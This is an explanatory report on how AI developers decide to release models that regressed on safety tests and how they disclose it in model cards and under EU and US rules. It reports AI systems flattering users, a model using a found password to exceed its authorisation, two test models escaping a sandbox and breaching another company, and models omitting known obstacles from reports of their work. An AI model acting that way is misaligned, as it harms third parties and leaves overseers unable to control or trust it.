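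In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* makes the broader criticism that OpenAI released the update prematurely and against its own Model Spec, which tells models not to be sycophantic. The criticism is strongest on testing, because OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't test for it.

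The episode led OpenAI to change its launch rules. The evaluations that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from proxy measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

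The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol raised a similar question, because its regression on self-harm appeared in simulated conversations but not in the online experiment. The release wasn't a clear breach of the 2025 commitment, because the commitment was about general behaviour and the online experiment counted bad replies rather than measuring user satisfaction. But the commitment was meant for cases much like this one, in which other evidence suggests a problem that doesn't appear in live data.

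### The GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, the tendency to give up when a task meets resistance. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones.

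Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the model lacks permission to open a folder it needs. A lazy model stops there, even if it could finish the job another way, while a model that goes beyond its scope finds a password and uses it to open the folder. These are errors in opposite directions, like over-refusal and policy violations, and training a model to persist can make it less lazy but more likely to go beyond its scope.

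A model that goes beyond its scope can do much more damage than one that stops too early, because it can harm people who never agreed to use it rather than just waste its user's time. Over the summer, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. The difference in potential harm could explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but released Sol with its regressions, though OpenAI hasn't published a common standard for the two decisions.

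Jain's statement also doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope. Whether a model clears the bar doesn't determine whether it did better or worse than its predecessor. Without the bar and the scores for both models, outsiders can't tell which standard OpenAI applied.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back 6.1. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes from the system card that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had given the way 6.1 reported on its work as one of two reasons for withholding it. Perhaps 6.1 was much worse and 6.2 was good enough, but OpenAI would have to publish 6.1's scores to show that.

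Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want the companies to withhold more models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes staff debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has adopted such a policy for its whole next generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, since staff may still use it. Withholding a model that breaks into computer systems prevents only part of the harm, whereas nearly all the harm from a model that writes more gore can be prevented this way.

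### When a competitor is less careful

A developer may also relax its standards because a competitor has lower ones. OpenAI's framework allows this if another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities in a tracked category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

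The case for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people ask OpenAI's model for help with an attack and the safeguards stop 990 of them. A competitor then releases an equally capable model that stops nobody. If 900 of the 990 turn to the competitor, OpenAI's safeguards now keep only 90 people from getting help, and they still wrongly block some legitimate users. But 90 is still a very large number if the attacks involve biological weapons, so whether the clause allows weaker safeguards depends on what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk.

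OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. If two companies both had this condition, neither could undercut the other, because each would have to remain the stricter of the two. But a less careful company with a comparable model and no such condition could still pull both down to just above its own level. The two companies would also have to judge that company's safeguards from outside, which critics of GPT-5 found hard to do fairly through an API.

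When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk already present from other companies' models, so a competitor's weak safeguards could make the group more lenient. This could happen without any announcement, because the public-announcement condition applies to formal changes in OpenAI's requirements and doesn't mention this assessment.

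Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This exception depends on how close the competitor is, while OpenAI's clause depends on what a competitor has released. The argument for Anthropic's exception is that if a careful developer stops, it loses influence and less careful ones take the lead. The argument against it is that leading companies are often close together, so the exception could apply most of the time.

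The clauses permit companies to loosen their safeguards but don't require it, and pauses still happened in 2026. Exame reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of pre-training (the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text) to strengthen security, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while raising billions of dollars and competing with Anthropic for business customers.

A developer doesn't need a clause that lets it relax its limits on hateful, sexual or self-harm content when a competitor is more permissive. It hasn't published a limit for such content, so it can match the competitor without confirming anything about that competitor or announcing a change.

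### What the European rules would require

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Developers must define tiers of risk, decide in advance what would make a risk unacceptable, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

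Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI compares a model's results with preset performance levels before release. If the remaining risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records why and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. In the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees the process. The written justification is better than a private judgement because a regulator can later check it against what happened.

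But the Code lets the developer define its own tiers, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft is a template that shows how a signatory might define them, but METR doesn't believe that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could therefore decide that giving worse replies to suicidal users is a systemic risk. OpenAI lists only the four required risks. Its definition also includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from "a single incident". A chatbot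 that contributed to 100 separate suicides would not exceed 50 deaths in any one incident.

A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. Broadly, the new model must create no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, and have no known differences, including in its behaviour or safeguards, that would increase systemic risk. Under METR's template, the developer then doesn't have to repeat the full assessment of its most capable models every six months or give independent evaluators access to the model.

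This resembles a non-inferiority test, but only for systemic risks. It would treat different regressions very differently:

| Regression | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| More sexual or hateful fiction | Outside the framework | Outside, unless the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |
| Worse replies about self-harm | Outside the framework | Could count as a risk to public health, but OpenAI's four categories leave it out |
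| More flattery and emotional pressure | Outside since OpenAI removed persuasion | May count if it amounts to large-scale manipulation |
| Weaker resistance to cyberattack jailbreaks | Safeguards must still be sufficient if the model has reached a capability threshold | Counts, and may disqualify the model from the "similarly safe" route |

The row on flattery is uncertain because OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic could still reach users before OpenAI applied the European criteria to it.

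Gemini 2.5 Flash could probably have qualified as similarly safe even with all its additional violations, if they were as mild as Google said. For GPT-6.2, by contrast, OpenAI would have to explain why the remaining loss of jailbreak resistance left the risk acceptable. The Code can be strict about a regression only if the developer has placed the harm within the Code's scope.

### Giving outsiders a part

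OpenAI already allows outsiders to contribute evidence, but it chooses whether to invite them, and they have no vote. Its advisory group may ask for independent expert opinions, and the company will work with third-party testers if it decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and submit its models to external evaluation, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing third-party evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

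An embedded evaluator would see the old and new models side by side, the results of live experiments, and earlier versions that the company chose not to release, which public testers usually can't see. In the GPT-4o case, an embedded evaluator could have asked why the A/B test used the same kind of feedback as the training. An auditor instead checks whether a company followed its own rules. Without a published limit on violation rates, an auditor could confirm that the right people had met and read the right reports, but not that they had applied a consistent standard.

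Others would let the companies decide. CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic". Developers also have a practical advantage because they can see how people use their products through ratings, conversation records and live experiments, which outsiders can't reproduce with a few hundred prompts.

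The GPT-4o episode weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. OpenAI had more information about its users than anyone else and misread it. The company wrote afterwards that it hadn't fully recognised how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But it noticed the problem within days, partly from its own data, and an outsider without those data might have been slower.

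Developers also have no special authority to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. People harmed by a more permissive model may never use it, so its user ratings can leave them out. In its first post on the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that one default can't suit 500 million people and said it was exploring ways to use democratic feedback to shape ChatGPT's behaviour. Letting each user choose a personality would settle matters of taste, but it wouldn't give a say to people harmed with the help of someone else's chatbot.

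## What developers disclose, and what the law requires

When a company releases a model that did worse on a safety test, outsiders usually learn of it from the model card published with it. Each developer chooses what its card includes, and the main developers report worse results in quite different forms.

### The same kind of loss in three documents

Three developers disclosed safety regressions in August and September 2026. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash broke policy on text prompts slightly more often than its predecessor. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm in simulated long conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse on requests that could reinforce disordered eating, such as those for calorie targets below safe levels. Through the API, 95.64% of the model's answers to these requests were harmless, compared with 96.89%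 for Claude Opus 5.

| | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.7 Flash, text | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, self-harm | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, disordered eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | Not given | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| New rate | Not given, only the rise of 1.17 points | 9.9% | 4.4% |
| Sample size | Not given | Not given | Not given with the score |
| Uncertainty | General remark that scores vary | "Statistically significant", no interval | No interval, but a remark that the gap on claude.ai is within the margin of error |
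| Over-refusal figure | Up 0.84 points | Not given | No benign requests refused |
| Reason for the loss | Mostly false positives or "not egregious" | Not given | Not given with the score |
| Mitigation | None specific to the loss | Monitoring after launch | None given with the score |
| Name of the decider | Not given | Not given | Not given with the score |
| Follow-up | None promised | Will investigate why offline and online tests disagree | None given with the score |

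Google DeepMind's format is the least informative about the size of a change because it leaves out the starting rate. But it puts the over-refusal figure next to the safety figures, so readers can see that the model got worse on both. OpenAI's format lets readers calculate the relative change and compare several versions of a model in one table, but it doesn't show whether the change benefited users.

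OpenAI's remarks on statistical significance are hard to interpret without the numbers behind them. On a test of extremist content that combined text with images, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.930, down from 0.982, raising its violation rate from 1.8% to 7.0%. OpenAI called this a "minor regression" with "low statistical significance". Readers can't tell whether the result narrowly missed the threshold for significance or gave no real evidence of a change.

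In the same card, OpenAI gives far more detail about biological weapons than about self-harm, for which it gives scores and a few sentences. For biological weapons, it states how many questions it used (350 on virology and 156 on laboratory troubleshooting), how human experts scored, and what result would count as a warning. It also explains that it skipped one test because two of the three results in that group were already below their thresholds, so the third couldn't change the conclusion.

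Anthropic's paired figures are the most useful of the three forms when they come with sample sizes. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, on 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. The model handled every harmful request safely and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). In another test, Anthropic gave the model 61 prohibited cybersecurity requests and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. It refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests, up from 66.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%.

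Readers can check that the 17.7-point rise in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if ten runs of each request gave no more information than one, there would be 61 independent results per model. The standard error of the rise would then be about 7.6 points, and the rise is 2.3 times that.

These figures come from Anthropic's summaries, which cover different subjects for different models. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Haiku 5.5 covers elections and the safety of models that act through software tools. Anthropic does report declines. For example, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% against 45.7%). But readers have to look in the full system cards to compare the models on one subject.

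### xAI, Meta and open-weight developers

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use, loss of control, and capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. A developer that assesses only these areas could release a model that gives worse replies to distressed users without publishing any measurement of the decline.

xAI's safeguards also complicate comparisons. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company places a fixed instruction before API conversations to remind the model of its safety policy, and it filters inputs. A refusal score measured with that instruction in place isn't comparable with OpenAI's scores for a model without system-level safeguards.

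Meta used to disclose little. For Llama 3.1, it said only that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" to malicious actors, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from FAR.AI. Meta's report on Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in 2026, is much more detailed. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), it includes results before and after safeguards, confidence intervals, sections on content safety and a changelog.

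Open-weight developers generally publish less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises safety sections that rely on general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how the developer tested it or what failed. A company that builds a product on such a model has no baseline for judging whether the next version is less safe. The paper also counts safety-related keywords and finds that the totals depend more on the developer than on a model's popularity. Meta and Google use more of them, and Alibaba's Qwen uses fewer. This is a rough measure, since a developer can write "safety" many times without reporting a test result.

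*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards. More than 90% included the technical categories it checked for, but often fewer than half included the safety-critical ones. These figures count any mention of a subject, so they probably overstate how many cards would reveal that a model scored worse than its predecessor on safety tests.

### Published but hard to see

A developer can publish a regression and still leave most readers unaware of it. Google long relied on colour to show which results had got worse. Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), shows improvements in green and regressions in red. A minus sign means an improvement in the safety rows but a regression in the tone row, so anyone who copies the text or can't distinguish the colours has to work out whether each change is good or bad.

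In the summary above that table, Google DeepMind reported only gains, writing that the model "outperforms Gemini 3 Pro across both safety and tone". But violations had risen by 0.10 points on text and 0.11 points on the multilingual tests, and only the image result had improved. Every change in the table was a third of a point or less, so it would have been more accurate to call the two models about equally safe. Google DeepMind did better in July, when it disclosed the loss on tone in its summary for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

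OpenAI's August summary is flawed in a different way because it doesn't distinguish drops in safety scores from gains. It says that Sol performed comparably to the older model except on gore and sexual content, and that Luna performed comparably except on gore. Only the table shows that Sol's gore score fell while Luna's rose. On prompt injection, OpenAI compares its new models with the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, a third baseline besides the two it uses for forbidden content and health.

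A model card can also come too late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and on 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the company still hadn't published a safety report. The six-page card that followed was provisional. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), last updated on 9 May, Google put off its detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available. People therefore used the model for weeks before they could read about its tests, and for longer before they could read a full account.

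When a final model card replaces a preview card, the earlier figures can disappear. Google avoided this with Gemini 2.5 Flash by printing the preview's results beside the final version's, so readers can see that the regression grew. But Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists one date and one link for each model. The date for 2.5 Flash is now 26 September 2025, three months after the June card, and the index doesn't show what changed.

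Model names can also be ambiguous. OpenAI released the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, while users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July versions. A regression in "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore affected only some users of models with that name. OpenAI made the difference clear by labelling each version with its month.

Changes to test names make results harder to follow over time. Google DeepMind wrote in a footnote to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card that the types of evaluation were the same as in the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite card and only their order had changed. But by then a row for unjustified refusals had taken the place of the one for instruction following, so Google had either renamed a test or replaced one. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) used the heading "Safe Completions" where the August card had "Disallowed Content". This is a smaller problem,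 because the subheading for the difficult prompts stayed the same.

Some information is spread over several documents. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for Google DeepMind's safety policies and evaluation approach, and the 3.6 Flash card refers them to the 3.5 Flash card. Other cards are so long that readers skip parts of them. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, thezvi writes that much of such a document has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and that he tried to skip the parts that looked as expected. Most people read less than he does, so the developer's summary largely determines whether they notice a decline in safety results.

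### What researchers want developers to publish

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safety measures. The earlier results show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work.

The researchers illustrate this with dangerous chemistry. They couldn't test models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and measured how often the models complied:

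| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The first test alone would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, and the second would make o1 look no more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though someone who got past o1's refusals would have access to a more knowledgeable model. The researchers admit that their thresholds for sorting the models (60% correct and 20% compliance) are arbitrary, and multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for the ability to help make a weapon.

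A model's underlying knowledge matters little for hateful stories or bad replies about self-harm, so the useful comparison is between the model alone and the finished product with its filters.

In June 2026, Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He considers a document strong if an outsider can follow the path from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. He praises Anthropic's Claude 4 card on these grounds. In it, Anthropic explains that it added stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Samadi finds Google DeepMind's short card for Gemini 3 Pro convincing only when read with a separate safety report.

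Samadi's study is one person's close reading, without scores that others could check, and it mostly covers severe risks. His test gives a harsher result for ordinary regressions, because none of the three from 2026 has a published threshold.

### What the law covers

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to writing a model report for the EU's AI Office. The public doesn't normally see the full report, but METR's template for signatories provides for public summaries "as necessary".

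The developer must update the report when the risks change materially. Under METR's template, a change in the model's propensities (what it tends to do) can require a new full assessment even if its capabilities stay the same. The developer also runs lighter tests after each phase of post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour. A model retrained to refuse less could therefore need to be reassessed. But these duties apply to systemic risks, so they cover an ordinary rise in sexual or hateful answers only if the developer has chosen to treat that rise as a systemic risk.

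In the August 2025 version of the template, METR also has developers explain in their model cards which risks they considered and why they included or excluded each. If companies did this, readers would at least learn why a risk such as self-harm was missing.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of that risk. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

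SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also be involved in a particular way, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Neither an ordinary content-safety regression nor a one-sided summary of one meets this definition. A loss of resistance to jailbreaks on weapons or cyberattacks, like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2, is closer to what the law covers.

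New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it is aimed at catastrophic harm and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. An ordinary drop in safety test scores would not by itself trigger these duties.

Illinois's audit law could add an outside check on developers' claims. Whether an audit would catch an ordinary safety regression depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the developer's own framework for catastrophic risk, the audit would not cover even a large rise in violations involving gore or self-harm.

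These limits may help explain why OpenAI's August card is much more detailed on biological weapons than on self-harm. But OpenAI's internal framework makes the same distinction, so the law can't be the only reason.

### Whether candour is punished

One objection to fuller disclosure is that it penalises honest companies. A developer that publishes a drop in its safety scores gives reporters a figure they wouldn't have if it had published nothing. A company that expects bad coverage will publish less, or publish in a form that is hard to turn into a headline.

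Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best evidence for this objection. Google published the preview's safety results itself, and TechCrunch covered them under the headline *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety*. A competitor that had the same regression but published no comparison would have avoided that headline.

However, Google drew criticism in the same spring for publishing too little about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune reported first that the model card was missing, and then that critics found it too thin. OpenAI had no sycophancy score to publish when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but users noticed the flattery within days, and the company had to explain itself publicly. The damaging figures on GPT-5 came from CCDH, which used 120 prompts per model. A large test by OpenAI would have been stronger evidence. A developer that doesn't publish its own results may lose the chance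 to explain a lower safety score.

These cases can't settle the question, because they leave out any regression that a developer kept to itself and no outsider found. Developers therefore probably do face a penalty for disclosing losses that users wouldn't notice, such as a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 4% on a difficult test. The penalty is weaker for losses that users or campaigners are likely to discover.

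Tests that outsiders run on every developer's models reduce the penalty for disclosing a lower safety score, because leaving the score out of a model card doesn't hide it. A developer is better placed if it has already explained the lower score. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan promises to run each new release on its benchmarks and publish every result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that uses common techniques for getting around refusals.

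Requiring every developer to disclose the same facts about each safety regression would address the objection more directly, because the most candid company would no longer stand out. None of the American laws clearly requires this for ordinary regressions, and the European Code leaves the choice to the developer.

### A disclosure entry for the GPT-5.6 self-harm result

A standard entry could be short enough to fit beside each regression in a card. This one uses OpenAI's August 2026 figures, with "blank" where the card doesn't give the information:

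| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) against GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) |
| Test | Share of replies that break policy in simulated long conversations involving self-harm |
| Conditions | Difficult cases, lowest reasoning setting, no filters |
| Starting rate | 3.3% |
| New rate | 9.9%, a rise of 6.6 points, or three times the old rate |
| Sample size | **Blank** |
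| Uncertainty | Statistically significant; interval **blank** |
| Over-refusal, old and new | **Blank** |
| Severity of the extra violations | **Blank** |
| Reason for the loss | **Blank** |
| Same test with filters on | **Blank** |
| Live experiment | No increase in undesirable replies observed; number of conversations **blank** |
| Mitigation | Monitoring after launch; any measure specific to this loss **blank** |
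| Name of the decider | **Blank** |
| Follow-up | Will investigate why offline and online results differ; date **blank** |

The sample size is the missing detail OpenAI could supply most easily, and it would change how readers interpret the result. If the test had 300 replies from each model, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 2.7 to 10.5 points. With 3,000 replies, it would run from about 5.4 to 7.8. Both ranges assume that the replies are independent, but replies in the same conversation aren't, so the true ranges would be wider.

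OpenAI would have to do more work to report the reason for the loss and the over-refusal figures. It would need a matching set of conversations in which a distressed user asks for something the model should provide, such as help writing to a friend or finding a counsellor. If Sol did much better on those, the loss might reflect a trade-off. If it did no better, users would have received more bad replies with no benefit on this subject.

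A dated follow-up would also keep the entry current. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on this test, and its October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has a section on the same kind of simulated conversation. Someone reading the August card would not learn about either.
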